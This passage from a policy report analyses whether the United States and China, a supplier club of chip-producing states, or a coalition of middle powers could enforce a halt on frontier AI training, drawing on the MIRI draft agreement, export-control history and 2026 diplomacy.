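The United States and China are the obvious candidates for a small group that could be enough. The case for including only these two has four premises: they hold most of the world's AI computing power and talent, nobody else would catch up soon, their allies and customers would follow them, and together they could stop any state that refused. Not all four are necessary. If no other country could reach the forbidden level during the restraint, the two would be enough even if nobody followed them. If another country could, the outcome would depend on whether they could persuade or pressure it to hold back.

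The evidence on computing power is the strongest. About 82 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the two countries, and American companies own many of the chips elsewhere, so American law reaches well beyond American territory. However, the remaining 18 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is still about 3.6 million, enough for 36 clusters of 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues also say that most frontier development is centred in the two countries, which is right about companies but less certain about people. DeepMind's researchers in London, for example, could go to work for a French employer if their American parent company had to stop.

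### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the fullest design for an agreement led by the United States and China. An Executive Council, starting with those two countries, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the limits and inspections. The council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Membership of the agreement itself would grow to as many countries as possible, so a few states would make decisions that nearly all would have to follow.

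| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Running existing models | Allowed |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Forbidden, with exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars |

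The limit of 16 chips supports the limits on training. At the chip speed assumed earlier for the 1,000-chip holdout, 16 H100s would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 18 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in about five years. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval rule within weeks, but would need years to break the ban.

Better methods would weaken this protection. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, then in about a year and a half, a one-year run on those 16 chips would match what 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP achieves today. The draft restricts research partly for this reason and partly because progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar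 discovery would shrink the 40-fold gap between a holdout with 1,000 chips and Grok 4 to less than sixfold, and cut the holdout's wait from 3.4 years to about 1.6. Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches outside deep learning that might need very little compute. Either kind of discovery could come from a country outside the agreement, with little warning to the two powers.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so the draft doesn't rely on voluntary declarations. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections, and each country could make its own checks. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices. Barnett sees some precedent in the START treaties,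 under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

The bargain would be uneven, because the United States would give up its technological lead. Both powers could also break out quickly, because the draft lets existing chips remain in use so that people can go on benefiting from current AI. If members scrapped the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but Scher and colleagues judge that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough without this step.

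They believe the draft would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written. They also say neither government was worried enough to do so, and they propose a staged approach that starts with confidence-building and transparency.

### How much time two countries could buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that others would catch up around six months after an American halt and "a couple of years" after a joint one. For both estimates, they cite the same 2025 chart of trends by country from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

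The estimates treat a lag as if it were a delay, which is only right in a special case. Without a halt, the leaders would reach the forbidden level in *L* months. With one, the closest outsider would reach it in *g* + *L*/*s*, by the earlier formula for followers, in which *g* is its time to the frontier and *s* its speed relative to the leaders'. The halt therefore delays the forbidden level by

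*g* + *L*(1/*s* − 1).

If the outsider matches the leaders' old speed, the second term disappears and the delay equals *g*, which is six months for the American halt and two years for the joint one. If it moves at half that speed and the forbidden level is two years away, each delay is two years longer. An outsider that can no longer copy newer models would probably slow down, so on this point the published estimates are more likely too low than too high.

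The six-month estimate of China's lag has held up well against later estimates of 6.5 and seven months. User votes on Arena suggest an even smaller gap. The best American model leads the best Chinese one by 39 points, which means it wins only about 55 per cent of direct comparisons, according to an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu. But these votes do not measure how quickly a Chinese company could train a better model without an American one to learn from.

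The estimate of "a couple of years" is harder to check. Extrapolating from the Institute for Progress's figures puts the best companies in other countries between ten months and two years behind, so the estimate is at the long end of that range. Open models that have already been published could shorten the time further.

The table shows how long the closest outsider would take to reach the forbidden level, assuming it needs two years to reach today's frontier and the two powers do nothing to slow it.

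| Distance from today's frontier to the forbidden level, at the leaders' old speed | Outsider moves at the same speed | At half the speed | At a quarter of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | 14 years |

In five of the nine cases, a five-year halt by the two powers alone would end before an outsider became dangerous. If the outsider needed only one year to reach the frontier, every figure would fall by a year and the halt would succeed in three cases. The slower speeds seem more plausible at first, though leakage could raise them as the halt went on.

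None of these times comes close to two decades. Restraint by the United States and China alone would not be enough for a halt as long as the MIRI draft allows. The result would depend on whether they could get other countries to join or hold them back.

### Monitoring mainly the United States

Scher and Thiergart's verification report includes a one-sided variant, in which monitoring falls mostly on the United States. This makes some sense because the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute and the leading companies, so inspections there would cover most frontier training. China would learn whether the United States was secretly racing ahead, and inspectors would have less need to enter Chinese military sites.

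Monitoring mainly the United States would be a fragile arrangement because China has ten per cent of the world's chips, about two million H100-equivalents, or enough for 20 clusters of 100,000. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped training under inspection and China did not, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It could then go further. The arrangement would therefore suit a short pause, or a slower pace that preserved some American lead, much better than a long halt. It would also depend on strict chip controls and on security good enough to stop the theft of American models.

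American politicians would have to accept foreign inspectors without getting equal access in return. They might do so if they feared their own companies' systems more than Chinese ones, but they would refuse if they mainly feared losing the AI race.

### Whether other countries would follow

Scher and colleagues think that a coalition including the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, some of them reluctantly. They expect governments to join as they come to understand the danger. Members could also offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or impose sanctions on those that refused. This forecast is based on the two countries' influence, and no comparable AI agreement exists to test it.

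Barnett identifies two developments that would break the premise. If AI development spread to more countries, more governments would need to be satisfied. If the world became more multipolar, with states less clearly aligned to Washington or Beijing, the two powers could not simply bring in their allies. He thinks such changes would be difficult to reverse and would also make chips harder to track, inspections harder to secure and threats of enforcement less credible. A war between the United States and China would be worse, since it could rule out even basic diplomacy on AI.

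Frontier development is becoming more concentrated for now because the American share of new chips is rising. A halt could reverse this, since four to eight states could probably train a model at today's level by 2029. The longer the United States and China waited to recruit the others, the more governments they would have to satisfy.

There are already signs that allies do not follow automatically. The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies hold two of the most important bottlenecks in chip production, did not sign the American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, speaking about the military balance, said Washington was not forcing countries in the Indo-Pacific to make an "existential choice" between America and China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon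 official says* (2026). The United States and China would probably have to press their partners much harder than that to build a worldwide halt.

How particular countries would react has to be inferred from their interests, since nobody has offered them such a halt.

A cap on training would end the French company Mistral's chance of catching up, while American and Chinese companies could keep running and selling the strongest existing models. France has resisted a superpower bargain before, when it refused to sign the partial test-ban treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated in 1963, and continued to test nuclear weapons. But Mistral needs imported chips, so France would struggle to hold out alone against both powers.

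The United Arab Emirates, which will run its Abu Dhabi campus with American companies, has the strongest reasons of any Gulf state to follow Washington. It would worry about whether the campus could still pay for itself. The MIRI draft allows people to run existing models, so members could guarantee the Emirates a share of that business.

India has no frontier developer and would give up little at first, but it would probably object on principle. It has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty allows only five states to keep nuclear weapons. An Executive Council of two would invite the same complaint. Scher and colleagues leave room to expand the council, though expanding it would make the agreement harder to change.

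Russia would be harder for the United States to influence. Washington already restricts Russian access to advanced chips, including rented ones, and has little left to withhold, so China would have to do most of the persuading. The Russian weekly AiF reports in *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек* that President Putin has said Russian developers can compete internationally. The claim is doubtful, given how little frontier training happens outside the United States and China, but it suggests that Moscow would expect something in return for restraint.

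The rules would also affect countries with no ambition to build frontier models. A university in any member country would have to move a cluster of more than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Governments might accept such rules more readily from a worldwide body than from two superpowers.

China's diplomacy makes it harder for Beijing and Washington to lead a halt. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi Jinping said in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform to give developing countries an alternative to expensive Western systems. To lead a halt of the kind MIRI proposes, China would have to stop releasing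 more capable open models to the countries it has promised to help.

States that resent the regime might still comply with it. A state without a frontier developer gives up little under a halt and gets the same protection as everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated for years to limit nuclear exports, even though many other countries objected to the privileges of the nuclear powers. Resentment matters more in states that could build dangerous AI themselves, because they can act on it.

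### Whether the two could stop the rest

Scher and colleagues believe that a "very ASI-concerned" coalition led by the United States and China could either bring in other developers or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. The coalition would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then use diplomacy and sanctions, and finally disrupt dangerous projects by other means.

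The United States and China can put more pressure on a holdout together than either can alone. A country that loses access to American chips today can turn to China for chips, cloud services, open models or political protection. China has few advanced chips to sell, but its support still weakens American pressure. If both refused to help, a holdout would have to rely on smuggling, the chips it already had and whatever it could make itself.

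The phrase "very ASI-concerned" matters because leaders who thought superintelligence might kill everyone could be expected to pressure friendly countries, while less worried leaders might protect them. Washington might be reluctant to alienate investors in the Gulf, and Beijing might be reluctant to coerce Russia. The two could then comply at home and still fail to restrain others. They also don't control all the most important supplies, many of which come from companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so even a pact between them would need help from several others.

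### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have not agreed to limit AI development. During 2026 they have set up a dialogue, promised to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, and reached an oral understanding about military decisions.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to restart talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May. It cites former American officials who said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Washington would have that reason to hold talks even if neither side intended to restrain itself.

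The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and establish the incident channel. Their statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), each describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on "risks and benefits". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives November as the date of the next round.

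The Huxiu essay connects the channel with a CNN report published two days before the September talks. CNN reported that in the spring an American military analyst had used a chatbot that wrongly identified nuclear components on a Chinese ship bound for Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the finding. Neither government had publicly linked the case to the channel, so the connection is the essay's inference from the dates. The case does illustrate how such a channel could prevent a mistake from becoming a military confrontation.

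Basic details were still missing in November. The essay notes that the governments had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The American trade representative had said that chip export controls were not on the agenda for the September talks. Any bargain in which China accepted limits on training would probably have to address those controls.

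Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the aims of the dialogue were to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

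The leaders' other remarks are mixed. According to AiF, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to introduce certain safety measures together. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders want regulation. Yet on the day they met, Trump told the other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chinese state media quoted Xi as saying the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the same week, Washington tightened restrictions on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote access to American chips.

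It is unclear whether the second round of the dialogue took place in November as planned, or what it produced. The two governments had not yet held it as of 24 November, according to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN, says both sides had confirmed the 27th as the date.

Even if the meeting went ahead, neither the dialogue nor the incident channel would limit AI development. Neither would set a training threshold, slow a company down, or require a government to declare its chips. The military understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could comply with it fully while training ever more capable models.

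Talks could still prepare for limits. Barnett recommends that the two countries tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are, because a later agreement would need that information and some trust in it. Abiri suggests they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring the dialogue closer to licensing. Both steps would go beyond the aims Bessent described.

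Progress on a narrower subject has been slow. In November, the two militaries were still working on an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing had announced two months earlier. The Korea Times attributes the delay partly to disagreements within the American administration. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It would be their fourth meeting of the year.

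## Would a club controlling advanced chips be enough?

Even a pact between Washington and Beijing would need help from the countries that supply the chip industry, so some proposals begin with those countries. A supplier club is a group of states that control a needed input and agree on whom to sell it to. If dangerous training needs advanced chips, and a few friendly governments control all of them, those governments could prevent such training in every other state without that state's consent. But China is building its own supply chain, and the club's members would still have chips they could use for dangerous training themselves.

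### How an AI chip is made

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia sells the most, and AMD, Google and Amazon also design their own. Their engineers use specialised software to lay out tens of billions of transistors. Most of this software comes from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and an American-based division of Germany's Siemens.

The designer sends the layout to a factory, nearly always one run by TSMC. MIRI notes that almost all AI processors come from a couple of TSMC's plants. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other companies with roughly comparable methods. A factory builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it and etch the pattern into the material below. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML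 makes machines that print with it. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and gets its light sources from a subsidiary in California.

Japanese companies are almost as hard to replace. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply and develop the film for extreme-ultraviolet printing. Other Japanese firms are the leading makers of the film, silicon wafers and tools that inspect the printing masks. Three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make much of the remaining equipment.

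The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate this market. TSMC or a specialist firm then joins the memory and the processor in one package.

The AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear suppliers control. Many steps in the AI chip chain have one to three manufacturers.

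### The shortest list of states

A newcomer could try to get chips in several ways, and the club would have to block all of them. To stop a newcomer from making its own chips, the club only has to block one necessary production step, even if the suppliers of every other step are willing to help. But if several countries can supply that step, they must all refuse.

| How a newcomer might get chips | Who would have to refuse |
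|---|---|
| Buy American designs such as Nvidia's | United States |
| Design its own and order them from a factory | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |
| Build a factory for current chips | The Netherlands |
| Build a factory for older, weaker chips | The Netherlands and Japan |
| Buy Chinese chips | China |

Leaving China aside, a club controlling advanced chips would need at least five members: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Belfield names the same five. Japan would be needed even without its film and wafers, because Nikon sells an older type of printing machine that uses deep ultraviolet light. Chinese factories already make AI chips with such machines by printing each layer several times.

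The club depends most on the states that already have working chip factories. If South Korea left, Samsung could make both processors and memory for an outsider with the machines it already has. The Netherlands' departure would help an outsider more slowly, because the outsider could buy ASML's machines but would need years to build a factory and learn to run it.

On paper, American law shortens the list. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, including those from TSMC and Samsung. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest American controls, confirms that this rule still applies to shipments worldwide. But the United States can use the rule only while the Taiwanese and South Korean governments tolerate it. Belfield writes that they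 currently cooperate because they share American concerns about China and want to preserve their alliances with the United States. These motives might not persuade them to refuse chips to India or France.

### Whether outsiders could manage without the club

The club would have power only while dangerous training needs many advanced chips. Belfield concedes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if larger models stopped improving reliably, if algorithms advanced significantly or if developers got better at training across many sites. Algorithms and distributed training are both improving. The club would therefore be better at stopping outsiders from going beyond today's largest models than at enforcing a low threshold such as the one in the MIRI draft.

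Outsiders also already have chips, which would stay competitive under a halt because the frontier would stop moving. A chip from 2026 could do as many operations in 2031 as it does now, so the stock would shrink only as chips wore out. Belfield argues that stockpiling would not help outsiders because newer generations make old chips uncompetitive within a few years or even months, but this is true in a race, where a developer has to keep up with rivals.

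Wear is slow. Suppose a tenth of all chips fail each year. Of the roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China, about 2.1 million would still work after five years, enough for 21 clusters of 100,000. If a quarter failed each year, about 850,000 would be left. Meanwhile, better methods would let each remaining chip accomplish more. If a fraction *f* of the chips fails each year and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r*, the useful capacity of the stock changes each year by a factor of

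*r*(1 − *f*).

The effective computing power of the existing chips shrinks only if *f*, the share that fails each year, is greater than 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the yearly factor of progress. Even if a halt slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, a third of the chips would have to fail every year to offset it. At a factor of 3, two thirds would have to fail. The club therefore has to find old chips rather than wait for them to age out, and those that American companies own abroad will be the easiest to find.

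Belfield proposes a registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. It could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later chips could also be located by sending them a coded signal, since the response would take longer from a chip that had been moved far away. Others might stop working unless they regularly received a signed permit. These features would have to be built into new designs, so the club could not count on them for chips already in use.

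A newcomer would find it extremely difficult to build a second supply chain. The present one took decades and trillions of dollars, according to Belfield, and even its established companies struggle to compete with the leader at each step. Only China has made enough progress on its own supply chain to matter during a halt of five or ten years.

### China outside the club

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on equipment in 2023. Morrison Foerster describes American policy since then as a steady expansion that has gone "in fits and starts". In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump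 administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

Policy on the H200, an Nvidia chip two generations behind its current Rubin line, has been even less steady. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Exporters had to show that their sales would not reduce supply to American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold in the United States. The chips also had to pass independent tests, and a 25 per cent tariff applied when they entered the United States on their way to China, which gave Washington a financial interest in the sales.

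Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them in November. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. Beijing had restricted imports to encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so this stock could have formed six clusters of 100,000 chips. During 2026, the Chinese government may have done as much as the American one to keep these chips out of China.

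The controls have put China far behind in relative terms, but its absolute capacity is still growing fast. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips, and will have 8.8 million in 2027. The current number is uncertain, since ChinaTalk puts it at only 2.7 million. World AI compute has been growing faster, so China's share would fall even as its stock nearly doubled. For a restraint regime, the stock matters more than the share, as it does with hidden chips.

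About 65 per cent of that 2027 capacity would come from American-designed chips. If the club somehow removed all of them, China would still have about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. Even if the Institute's total is twice the true figure, China would have enough left for 15 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

China's weakest point is memory. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that the United States bars SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron from selling it to China. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, is reportedly doing an early trial run of a type of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei already sells AI chips with high-bandwidth memory of its own design but doesn't disclose who makes it.

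Huawei is trying to close this gap quickly. According to iXBT's *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), its Ascend 960 chip, due in early 2027, should move data to and from memory at 9.6 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300. The article cautions that this compares memory, not overall speed, and that Huawei's new way of bonding memory layers could lower the share of usable chips. Even if the chip is fast, Huawei may not be able to make millions of them, and its total output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

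After four years of chip controls, the best Chinese models are still only about half a year behind the American ones, which is the most discouraging part of the record for supporters of a supplier club. Nobody knows how large the American lead would be without the controls, and Chinese developers could learn from American models, which would stop improving under a halt. The controls also had gaps, such as rented chips, that a club determined to prevent a catastrophe would presumably close. But the record gives little reason to think that refusing chips could hold back a country as capable as China for five years. The same approach might work much better against a state with few engineers and a small stock of chips.

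### China inside the club

If China joined, the club would have six members and no serious rival supplier. MIRI thinks a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it "virtually impossible" for any outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

For now, China would add little to the club's power over other countries because it has few chips to spare. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans for large-scale exports while demand at home exceeds supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. He allows for limited sales to countries with an urgent need. Even limited sales could be dangerous, since 3 per cent of the 3.1 million H100-equivalents in the earlier estimate would be about 93,000, close to the top of Barnett's range for a frontier training run. China's membership will matter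 more as its output grows.

China would probably join only if the other members relaxed their controls on it. If the agreement then collapsed after three years, China would have more and better chips than if it had stayed outside. It might also keep building its own supply chain in case the others cut it off again. To limit the first danger, MIRI's plan would require a state that withdraws to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. A state that had decided to race would have little reason to comply, so the other members would need to be ready to enforce the requirement.

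### Members would keep their own chips

A supplier club limits outsiders but does not by itself restrain its members. This matters more than any gap in the supply chain, because the United States has most of the world's AI compute and the strongest developers. A club that denied chips to everyone else while American companies kept training would not restrain the most likely source of danger.

The club can slow outsiders, but only a separate promise by its members to stop could make it a sufficient group.

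Export controls may even speed up members' own development. Chip factories have limited capacity, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China is available to an American customer. The US government recognizes this, since it requires that H200 exports not reduce supply to American buyers. Such controls redistribute chips without reducing the total. A restraint regime would also have to cap members' purchases or limit factory output.

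Belfield argues that a secure lead would relieve the pressure to race and give developers time for safety work. That would help only if the leaders used the time for it, and American companies would still be competing with one another.

A club could restrain its members if it applied its rules to them too. The suppliers would then have to limit their own AI development as well as withhold chips from outsiders. South Korea and Japan also have model developers, so they would have to stop along with the United States and China.

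### Using chips to win members

Several proposals would offer chips to states that accept limits on AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes a version called jurisdictional certification. A new international organisation would check whether each state's laws and enforcement met agreed standards, and would certify the state, not its companies. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those states. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a state would have to help enforce the rules against others to keep its certificate.

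This resembles Nordhaus's climate club, which states join to gain access to trade. It lets governments regulate in their own way and does not need every state to join at the start. However, it covers only civilian AI, so a government could meet the standards while its armed forces developed a dangerous system.

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and preventing non-members from undercutting these efforts. They could do the last by restricting chip exports and access to cloud computing. The plan includes a promise of domestic restraint, which an ordinary supplier club lacks. Regulation would not necessarily mean a halt, though, so the plan's strength would depend on how strict the members' rules were.

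Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, states could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency found that they met its safeguards. He expects members to refuse chips to "compute havens", countries that attract developers by leaving them unregulated. He acknowledges that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the arrangement, and that smugglers and Chinese chipmakers would have more reason to evade it.

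The other part is a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. It would begin with a pilot project, grow, and then absorb the remaining private and national projects. The last stage would be agreements with adversaries. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because the technology has obvious military uses and theft would be very likely. His partnership could replace several competing Western projects with one, though it would not halt AI development. If the chips went only to the partnership, members could not easily run rival projects, and foreign inspectors would later have one main site to watch.

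Belfield ranks the partnership against private projects and a purely national project on seven qualities. In his own judgement, the partnership comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. Leaving adversaries until last also means that China would spend the earlier stages racing against a united group of Western governments, which might make it less willing to stop.

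Access to chips persuades states that have to import them. Suppose chips are worth *v* to a state, membership costs it *c*, and it could supply a fraction *h* of its needs without the club. It gains by joining if

(1 − *h*)*v* > *c*.

With *v* at 10 and *c* at 3, a state that imports everything would lose 10 by staying out, so it would join. China, with 35 per cent of its capacity from its own designs, would lose 6.5 and would also join. But once China could supply more than 70 per cent of its needs, it would do better outside. These values are only illustrative, and a government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage would put *c* much higher. Still, the offer becomes less attractive to China as its chip industry grows. It gives the United States little reason to join, unless Taiwan, the Netherlands and other suppliers were prepared to withhold their products from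 Washington too.

One of Belfield's technical ideas could constrain the United States. Chips could block a frontier training run until several governments had approved it with digital signatures, which would give each government a veto. American companies would have to build this veto into their chips, and the US government would have to let them.

### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The closest thing to a chip club today is Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), so the group covers the Netherlands at least through the EU. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax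 Silica* also counts Taiwan, which would give all five states on the shortest list a place in the group.

None of them has promised to restrain its AI development. The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages members to cooperate on everything from minerals to "frontier foundation models" and to give trusted partners access to new technology. On security, it mentions only cooperation in enforcing members' "respective policies", so each government still chooses its own export controls. By August, 35 countries had also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which favours a "pro-growth regulatory environment". Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, described its approach as "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

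The San Francisco Declaration, the supply-chain accord that ten members signed in November 2026, goes further on protecting technology from outsiders. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which calls this protection a "shared endeavor" and includes plans for five working groups on subjects such as security, wider use of AI and "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The declaration doesn't list countries to refuse, set a procedure for deciding on sales or penalize a member that sells anyway.

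Some commentators saw Pax Silica as a club whose members could use their control of the chip supply chain against others, but the State Department has always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Bean notes that critics call the group non-binding and unfocused and say it leaves out important countries such as Canada. China's foreign ministry responded to the November declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA.

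Membership doesn't guarantee access to American chips, either. In the week of the San Francisco Declaration, the United States introduced new licence requirements for exports to two of the ten signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with exemptions for some companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that Israel, another signatory, is outside the group of countries whose chip designers can become "authorized". Unless it gets separate approval, an Israeli designer may therefore need an American licence to get an advanced chip from a factory. A restraint regime that offered chips in return for joining would have to make access more dependable.

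## Could a coalition begin without the United States and China?

The two groups considered so far both include the United States. The last candidate would start without the United States or China and try to bring them in later. Its founders would be middle powers such as Germany, India and Japan, which have considerable economic or military power but little chance of catching up at the AI frontier. This coalition would have to grow to become a sufficient group, because the two states closest to the forbidden level would be outside it at the start.

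### The 2025 proposal

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes the main design for such a coalition to two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. One of the researchers summarised it on the forum LessWrong as eva b. The design follows from the team's earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which predicts that superpowers will race to superintelligence unless international coordination prevents it. The race would end in one superpower dominating the world, humans losing control of the technology, or a war started by a state that saw it was about to lose.

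A middle power can neither win the frontier AI race nor stop it alone. It can ally itself with one superpower, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to succeed, the superpower would have to win the race, keep control of its AI systems and avoid a major war. Even then, nothing would oblige it to respect its ally's sovereignty.

The researchers conclude that most middle powers would do better to join forces and prevent anyone from building superintelligence, including the superpowers. Members would accept a system of limits and inspections such as the one in Articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues. The middle-power agreement is meant to spread that system without the United States and China and then push them into it, by four means:

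- Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.
- Penalties for dangerous research outside the system would rise in steps, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- The agreement would attach a response to each red line in advance, and all members would act together. A superpower would then know what to expect, and its retaliation would fall on the whole group.
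- In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence, on the contestable legal ground that the most dangerous research is equivalent to an armed attack.

The agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The researchers think a group this size could put real pressure on a superpower, and that it could form without one. Below that threshold, members would not have to antagonise anybody or make large sacrifices for a group too weak to achieve anything. Each state could also see how many others were willing to join before it took a risk. The rule deals with part of Schelling's problem, since no state has to restrain itself until the group reaches the threshold. But the rule fixes the threshold in advance, and the group might have to be much larger to make its members better off.

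### Which states could meet the 20 per cent rule

Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* puts world output at $123.6 trillion, using projections from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under the researchers' rule, the coalition therefore needs a combined GDP of about $24.7 trillion. The United States and China produce 42 per cent of world output, so a coalition without them would need countries that produce a little over a third of the rest.

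The table combines that total with the national figures in *Largest economies in the world* and adds about $1 trillion for Taiwan. The population shares are approximate.

| Members | Share of GDP | Share of population | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
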